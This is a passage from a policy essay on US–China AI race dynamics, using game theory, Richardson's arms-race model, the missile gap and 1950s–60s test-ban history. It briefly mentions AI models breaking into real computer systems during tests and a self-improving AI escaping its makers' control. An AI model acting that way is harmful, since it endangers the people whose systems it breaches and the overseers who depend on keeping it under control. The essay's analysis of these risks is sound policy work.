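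Beliefs about the rival matter as much as beliefs about the technology. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds, accepting a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% one. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the government would be safer holding back.

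Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. If the value of mutual restraint in the stag hunt rises from 4 to 10, a state needs to be only 12.5% sure that its rival will also go slow. But a state must be much surer if going slow alone is ruinous. If mutual restraint is still worth 4 but the payoff for going slow alone falls from 1 to −10, the state must be 92% sure. People who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage usually think that losing would be ruinous, so they'll probably demand better proof than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

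Public statements can help a little in a stag hunt, where each side needs to know that the other also wants to go slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival wants to go slow doesn't change either side's best choice.

### When rivals meet again

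Real states choose repeatedly and can respond to cheating in later rounds, so restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state promises to go slow as long as the other does, and to race forever once the other cheats. Whether the promise holds depends on the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now.

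With the payoffs in the table, a state that keeps the promise gets 3 in every round. A state that cheats gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, so it gains one point now and loses one point in each round after that. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheater gains an extra point in each of those rounds before its losses begin, and restraint holds only if δᵏ is at least 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rival must notice within six rounds, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. The limit rises to 13 rounds for a more patient state with a factor of 0.95 and falls to three at 0.8.

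The threat of punishment works only if there is a later round in which to punish. If both states know which round is the last, both race in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. Because they will race in the last round regardless, they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end also weakens the threat, but less. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that could end the game in any round.

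The chance that a race will end makes future cooperation count for less, just as impatience does. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each round carries a 20% chance that somebody wins for good, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The rival must then notice cheating within two rounds instead of six. The prize for finishing first, which this calculation leaves out, makes the problem worse. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, lasting cooperation is possible if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual caution brings greater benefits in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

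Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no treaty would last because a state only months behind on AGI could be left behind permanently. In the passage, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argued that states would be too tempted by breakout, a sudden move beyond an agreement's limits to gain a lead before others can respond.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that winning an AI race would end the game. He argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because AI could not reliably destroy the rival's arsenal in a first strike or provide a perfect defense against it. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race could still compete and retaliate, so the threat of punishment would keep some of its force. But this could make leaders more patient only if they shared his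 view.

Rivals that wait too long to agree may also lose the chance to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. Evenly matched firms can both pause until their capabilities get too far beyond what safety research can handle, after which they race. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make a slower pace easier to sustain. None of these guarantees it, because the firms can still keep each other racing at full speed even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

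### A model of cutting corners

In the games so far, states can only race or go slow, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor decide how much safety to give up.

The model has n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

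A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score in the race, which can decide most races when µ is small but few when µ is large.

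When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, an average loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, cutting safety brings no net gain, so the teams choose complete safety.

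If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the fewest precautions, to make up for their weakness. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous. The highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

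| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when enmity between the teams is halved or when ability counts for more in developing the technology. It is much more dangerous with five teams than with two. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. A team that knows a rival is just behind drops its precautions, while one that knows nothing has to prepare for an average rival. However, more knowledge doesn't always add danger. With half the enmity and µ (the importance of ability) at 1, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

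Nobody can measure µ or e for real laboratories, so the percentages are not forecasts. The result on information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes the model by adding luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

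A state can also start a race that it would have avoided if it had known more about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The United States and China know a fair amount about each other's released models, because anyone can test them, but much less about what each other's laboratories hold back. Whether they should reveal more depends on how decisive a small lead is. People have some reason to fear openness if they expect a lead of a few months to decide the race, but reason to want more of it if they expect a long contest. Sarah Kreps's case for a faster and more transparent race is therefore weakest if a slight lead is enough to win.

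### When safety work speeds up deployment

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that safety research can backfire. In their model, two rival states decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Safety research reduces the danger each time a state uses the technology, but it can also lead a state that was holding back to go ahead.

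Safety research can make a disaster more likely if it encourages states to deploy. Suppose two states refuse to deploy a system with a 25% chance of causing a disaster but would accept a 15% chance. If researchers reduce the risk to 15%, both states deploy, and the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to about 28%, assuming that the two risks are independent. This is called risk compensation, and drivers do something similar when they go faster because their brakes are better. It matters only where states are still holding back. If they are already deploying the most dangerous systems, safer versions lower the risk. Safety research is therefore more reliable when states also agree to limit deployment, so that they can't respond to safer systems by taking more risks.

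Stafford and colleagues also found that the state that is behind avoids the risky technology until it has caught up if it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. If the rivals are very hostile and it is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. China's capability lag of roughly four to nine months might be short enough for such a gamble. If so, a policy that keeps China just behind could be more dangerous than either parity or a wide American lead.

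The worry about laggards has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the pattern its title describes. In each round of the game, two players who both developed unsafely earned 2 points each, and two who both developed safely earned 1. But unsafe players also accumulated a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, while two who never did could expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Mutual safety therefore had the higher expected score once the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 13%, although the unsafe choice still earned more in every round. A government's decision is very different from a move in an experimental game, but the game shows how a danger that builds up slowly can fail to change the next decision.

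### The security dilemma

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described a related problem called the security dilemma. A state arms itself to be safer, which makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too. This can happen even if neither state wants a war or a lead. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack has the advantage over defense and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defensive weapons are effective and recognizable as defensive, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone.

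Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software bugs is useful for both attack and defense, so an outsider can't infer a government's intentions from the model it builds. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage over defense.

Security measures that involve no weapons, such as chip controls, can also give a rival reason to hurry. Each response then gives the other side another reason, so a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can get worse over time. The Cold War's imaginary "missile gap" is a famous example.

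### What the games leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly set their own pace, and the Commerce Department, the president and Congress can want different things at the same time. Abraham and colleagues instead treat each state as a single player, assuming that governments guide their companies' choices and can always tell them to speed up.

Companies also race for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers and investors even if China had no AI industry, so national rivalry doesn't explain all of the haste. A government can address this part of the race without a treaty by imposing the same penalty or testing period on all its developers, which changes the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma, but no authority can do that to two superpowers. Profit can also favor caution. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash,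 which would slow the hasty developer.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and small changes in them can turn one game into another. If the country in second place can copy the leader cheaply, losing does less harm, and the prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt. Distillation may already make such copying cheap for China. The payoffs may also differ between the two countries, because one expects to gain more from winning or worries less about losing control. One government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to start a race, because it will race whatever its rival does. A rival with stag hunt payoffs, which would have gone slower if the first government had, then does better by racing too.

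## Why can a race framing escalate without limit?

Game theory can explain why two rivals start racing, but simple games don't show how far they will go. Before the Second World War, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson developed the standard model of a race as a process in which each side keeps adjusting to what the other has just done. The model shows why some arms build-ups level off while others keep growing.

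### Richardson's equations

Richardson used one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two countries' levels of armament are x and y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b represent fatigue and expense, because a larger arsenal costs more to maintain and is harder to expand. The terms g and h are grievances, the hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

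Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second responds by adding l/b units, and the first then adds another kl/ab. If ab is greater than kl, the increases shrink with each round and the build-up settles, but if kl is greater, they get larger each time and the build-up grows without limit.

In the simplest example, a and b are both 1, the grievances are equal, and both countries start with no arms. If k and l are both 0.9, each country's arms change at a rate of 0.9x − x + g, or g − 0.1x. That rate falls to zero as x approaches 10g, so each side's arms level off there. If k and l are both 1.1, the rate is g + 0.1x, which is always positive and rises with x, so both countries arm faster and faster.

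| k and l | Level after 2 units of time | After 10 | After 30 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3g | 2g | 2g | 2g |
| 0.9 | 1.8g | 6.3g | 9.5g | 10g |
| 0.99 | 2g | 9.5g | 26g | 100g |
| 1.1 | 2.2g | 17g | 191g | None |

Early on, a build-up that will level off looks much like one that won't. Near the threshold between the two, small changes in how strongly the countries react make an enormous difference to how large the build-up gets.

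One calm country can stop the escalation by itself, because escalation depends on the product of k and l. If l stays at 1.1 but the first country lowers k to 0.5, the calm country's arms level settles at about 3.3g and its rival's at about 4.7g. The calm country ends up behind, as opponents of unilateral regulation fear, but neither country keeps arming without limit.

Slow reactions can destabilise an arms build-up that would otherwise level off. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) study a version of the model in which governments respond to past arms levels. By their formula, when k and l are 0.9, the balance is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 0.83 units of time. With a longer delay, any difference between the two countries grows into ever wider swings, with each country ahead in turn.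 If the unit is a year, the limit is about ten months, which is less time than a government needs to fund and build a missile force.

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments sometimes do stop to think, and nobody has measured k or a for AI, so the model can't predict how the AI race will go. But it shows which attitudes make a build-up more likely to escalate without limit.

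### What a race framing changes

A race framing describes AI development as a contest that one state will win. It can push every term in Richardson's equations toward escalation.

A race framing strengthens each side's reaction to its rival, because in a race any progress by one side is a loss for the other. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere." By that standard, even a Chinese advance with no military use calls for an American response. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes both Schumer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. Hegseth's view lowers a, the restraint that comes from cost and danger. If k and l are 0.9, lowering a and b from 1 to 0.8 removes the limit, because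 ab falls to 0.64, which is less than kl at 0.81.

A race framing also changes the goal. A country that wants enough arms to deter an attack can stop when it has them, but a country that wants more than its rival can't stop until the rival does. If each wants 10% more than the other, they can't both succeed, and they are in the runaway case with k and l at 1.1.

Grievance can also grow, because races involve prestige. In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, as summarized in ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was close to pursuing détente with President Dwight Eisenhower in 1960, and would have continued even after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. He changed his mind, she says, because Eisenhower publicly flaunted America's ability to spy on him. If people treat each new AI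 model as a national victory, a rival government may likewise feel it has to respond to an advance that doesn't threaten it.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the rhetoric of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could help bring about a real race. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that each round of investment looks aggressive to the other side and provides fresh evidence that the race is real, which worsens the security dilemma.

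### The missile gap

The United States has previously built up its forces in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In November a panel of advisers under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report that exaggerated Soviet missile strength.

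Official forecasts then rose quickly. In December 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev contributed to the rise by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 by 1963, against 130 for the United States.

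John F. Kennedy, then a senator seeking re-election, spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it, because U-2 planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no large missile force. But he could not publish the photographs without admitting to illegal flights. The photographs also did not cover the whole country, so General Curtis LeMay could argue that the missiles were in the areas the planes had missed. Officials briefed Kennedy in July 1960, but he kept using the claim, and historians still disagree about how much he knew.

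Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. In January 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined images from the secret Corona satellites. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the gap, but none of the images showed Soviet launchers, which were large enough to be easy to spot. McNamara soon told reporters that if there was a gap, it was in America's favor. By September, US intelligence put the Soviet force at no more than 25 ICBMs. The actual number was four, while the United States had dozens.

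The American build-up went ahead anyway. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman program, which put missiles in underground silos, and Polaris, which put them on submarines. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles. President Lyndon Johnson said that year that satellite photographs had shown American guesses were far off, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

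In Richardson's terms, the United States was reacting to an estimate of y that was far too high. Correcting the estimate did not undo the reaction, because by then the programs had budgets, factories and supporters in Congress. However, the false alarm can't explain the whole build-up, since both programs had begun under Eisenhower and the armed services had their own reasons for wanting them. The build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, which is one reason historians give for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

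### Did each side really react to the other?

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara set out a general theory based on this experience. He argued that each side responds to whatever the other builds, or even seems likely to build, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. He admitted that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

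McNamara's main example was missile defense. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, and both would have spent a great deal for nothing. Earlier that year he had urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defenses. According to ChinaTalk, Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" McNamara then announced a limited American system in the same speech in which he explained why such systems fuel arms races.

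Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, attacked the theory in his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen well below its level around 1960. If exaggerated fears had been driving an endless build-up, the forecasts should have been too high and spending should have kept rising.

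Wohlstetter's evidence seriously challenges any claim that arms races always spiral. But his comparison began after the missile gap, so it left out the clearest case of exaggerated fear. Spending can also fall because a country has finished a large purchase. The United States bought most of its missiles in a hurry, so it could spend less afterward while the Soviet Union caught up. Wohlstetter's article also helped bring about Team B, an outside review of the CIA's estimates whose alarming report remains highly controversial.

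Soviet behavior does not fit a simple pattern of action and reaction either. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown complained that the Soviet Union built whether America built or cut. In the model, such a country has a large grievance term, and its rival's restraint does little to slow its buildup.

The United States stopped adding missile launchers partly because McNamara had set a fixed goal for them. He wanted forces that could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of its industry. By that standard, 1,000 Minuteman missiles were enough, and the United States held to that number even as the Soviet Union overtook it in ICBMs. Both countries kept improving their weapons, including by putting several warheads on each missile.

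### Is China running the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that current American fears about China are also largely mistaken. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he disputed the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

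In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. They found no sign of a crash program to build AGI, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. After DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released strong models in 2024, the government pushed harder for businesses to use AI. In their view, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies, which raise fears of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

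China's later plans mostly support this reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The article draws on a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his conclusions, but readers can check the plans themselves.

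Transformer also describes an episode that recalls the missile gap. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. More recently, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, to support requests that included faster data-center construction and looser copyright rules. A company seeking money or lighter rules may be right about a rival state, but governments should check its claims against other sources.

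There is also evidence that China is competing hard. Anthropic points out that Beijing has poured tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that China's armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also counts wide adoption of AI as part of the competition between the two countries, and by that standard the AI+ Initiative is competitive too. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. China is clearly a rival in AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first.

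China could still come to behave as Americans expect. The Trump administration declared at the start of its AI plan, published in July 2025, that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai at the time, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks of the think tank New America that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but a race framing in one country could weaken restraint in another in this way. In September 2026, after Amodei said that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition," as Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

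Policies can provoke a response as well. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. If China believed that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming lead, it might see a closing window and act before the lead became permanent, Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?*

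AI can also spread in a way that missiles did not. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that speeding up can speed up a rival too. In Richardson's equations, this would make l larger even if the rival felt no fear, because the leader's progress helps the follower build.

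### What would count as winning?

The space race ended, at least symbolically, when Americans walked on the Moon. The Trump administration promises in its AI plan to win the AI race "just like we won the space race," but AI has no agreed equivalent of the Moon landing.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that winning could mean military or economic supremacy, which call for different policies. A government preparing for war would keep its best systems from other countries, whereas one seeking economic power would want to sell to them. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five AI races between the United States and China, according to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories,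 and each could claim to be winning or fear that it was losing.

For people who expect superintelligence, the finishing line is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI has a single critical point only if it can suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability. In that case, its makers would have no time to correct mistakes between one version and the next, and would probably lose control of it. If progress is more gradual, the post argues, there is much less reason to think that being first is crucial. However, a slower takeoff could still leave one country with a large and growing lead. A sudden takeoff would give the race its clearest finishing line, but the winner would also be least likely to keep its advantage.

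When a race has no finish line, a government cannot know when it has done enough to stop. McNamara could calculate how many missiles would survive an attack and what they would destroy. No government has published a comparable standard for how much AI capability is enough.

### What could limit the race?

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and writes that "the only constraints are financial and physical."

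Money may limit an AI race less than it limited the nuclear arms race. Missiles earned nothing, so each one added to the burden on government budgets. Frontier AI has paying customers, and companies can finance more of it from revenue and investment. But if sales disappointed investors, they could withdraw, and American companies might then have to cut back regardless of what China was doing, unless the government paid instead.

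Electricity and chips set firmer limits. Arbel and Tokson expect the main bottlenecks to be in hardware, industrial capacity and power, and think competitors may have the advantage in some of these areas. China is short of advanced chips but has abundant cheap energy, so China and the United States would run into different limits at different times. These limits are unrelated to safety, so a country might not run out of electricity until well after its AI becomes dangerous. Better algorithms could then let it go further with the same chips.

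Fear of accidents could restrain both sides, but so far it has had little effect on the race. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Within days, Trump and Johnson again stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A major accident might change that, but each government could also conclude that it needs better AI to protect itself from the other's.

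The last possible limit is that further AI progress may bring smaller and smaller military gains. James Fearon's argument that AI can't overcome a nuclear deterrent implies such a limit, since beyond some point a better model would not make attacking a nuclear power any safer. Bauschard adds that a better benchmark score does not produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, energy and trained people. But in wars short of nuclear war, small improvements can still matter. In cyberattacks, for example, a somewhat better model may find a weakness that the defender's model misses, so both sides have reason to keep improving. Diminishing returns slow a race only if leaders notice them. McNamara had noticed them by the mid-1960s, but Kosygin still wanted missile defenses.

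### If the rivalry is real

Critics of race framing must answer the objection that renaming the rivalry won't end it. The United States and China have conflicting interests, their companies compete for customers, and both militaries want AI. An American president who stopped using the word "race" would not persuade DeepSeek to train smaller models, and might lose support for the chip controls and security measures that protect the American lead. Even Bauschard, who thinks the case for racing is badly incomplete, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

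The rivalry is real, but it doesn't determine how strongly each side reacts. In Richardson's model, two countries with the same grievances can level off or escalate forever, depending on how strongly each reacts to the other's arms (k and l) and how much the burden of its own arms restrains it (a and b). American leaders can't set China's reaction, but they can decide how much weight to give a new Chinese model and how much danger to accept in response. Dropping the word "race" would achieve little unless policies changed with it.

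We should be able to test which view is closer to the truth. If race framing drives the competition, spending and deregulation should jump after alarming news about the rival, even when the news turns out to be false. If other interests drive it, spending should follow revenue, chip supply and each country's own plans. Wohlstetter similarly found that American budgets had not spiraled upward. The timing of single events won't show which view is right. For example, Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but that was also his first day in office, and he had promised to revoke the order during his campaign.

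If Beijing began to concentrate the country's best chips in one secret project, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI, although it would not show whether American rhetoric had helped to cause it. Analysts could also repeat Wohlstetter's test by recording today's forecasts of Chinese AI and comparing them a few years later with what China has built. But Americans believed in the missile gap until they could see that the Soviet Union had not built the predicted missiles, and satellites cannot show whether China has built an unreleased model.

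## How did arms control treaties emerge after the Cuban Missile Crisis?

The superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis ended. Most of the treaty's contents predated the crisis, although people often credit the crisis with producing it. The treaty bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allows them underground. The superpowers had argued for five years about how to detect underground tests. By 1961, American satellites could count Soviet missile launchers, but no instrument could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

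### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. It called for an international authority that would control nuclear materials and send inspectors to look for secret bomb programs. No country would have been able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States promised to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

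Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb program while the United States still had the world's only nuclear weapons. It would also have lost the protection of its veto in a United Nations where America's friends had a majority. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls later. Washington would not give up its bombs for a promise it couldn't check, and three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

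The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first continued after the plan. As late as the end of 1961, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin insisted that general and complete disarmament had to come before inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to US State Department records.

### Fallout and the Geneva experts

A ban on testing was a much smaller goal, and the public had an immediate reason to want one. In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew later died. Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. American public support for a test ban rose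 from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. Governments kept testing anyway. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

President Eisenhower wanted a halt to nuclear testing partly to improve his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, answered that the United States needed tests to stay ahead. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe undercut that argument. The panel expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would protect that lead. It also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could make serious cheating very risky. A few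 days later the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests, and Washington came under pressure to respond.

Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to let scientists study the monitoring problem first. Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva that summer. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that drifts across borders, while an underground explosion may produce only a tremor. The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

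The scientists agreed on what instruments could do but left open the political questions of who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection by foreign or international inspectors. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. Negotiations on a permanent ban began in Geneva on October 31, after all three countries had carried out some last tests.

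### A scientific error and a spy plane

The experts' plan was in doubt within months. In January 1959 American officials announced that, based on data from recent underground tests, instruments would be unable to tell many more earthquakes from explosions than expected. That meant more inspections, so the Soviet delegation treated the announcement as a diversion. It was right to doubt the numbers, because the Air Force office behind the analysis had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

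Opponents of a ban then worked out how a country could cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity would shake the ground far less. In theory, the method could reduce the signal of a 100-kiloton test to that of a half-kiloton test. The faulty American estimate put the number of Soviet tremors of that size at about 1,715 a year. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of a million cubic meters. Some of Eisenhower's advisers thought nobody could dig one that large, but after a briefing in July 1959 Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests."

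Eisenhower had already proposed a smaller agreement in April 1959, when the talks were stuck on a Soviet demand for a veto over inspections. It would have banned only tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev rejected this and insisted on a complete ban, but he offered to accept a fixed number of inspections that neither side could veto.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to an agreement to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend while scientists worked on detection. The leaders were to decide the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On May 1 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. It might have failed anyway. In July the Soviet delegation finally offered three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted 20.

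### The moratorium collapses

For almost three years, none of the three countries tested, although no treaty obliged them to stop. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would hold off. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, faced the same pressure from the Pentagon to resume, but a panel of his science advisers saw no urgent need, and he worried about how the rest of the world would react.

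During the crisis over the status of West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced on August 31, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. Kennedy and Macmillan offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev turned it down. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground American tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times."

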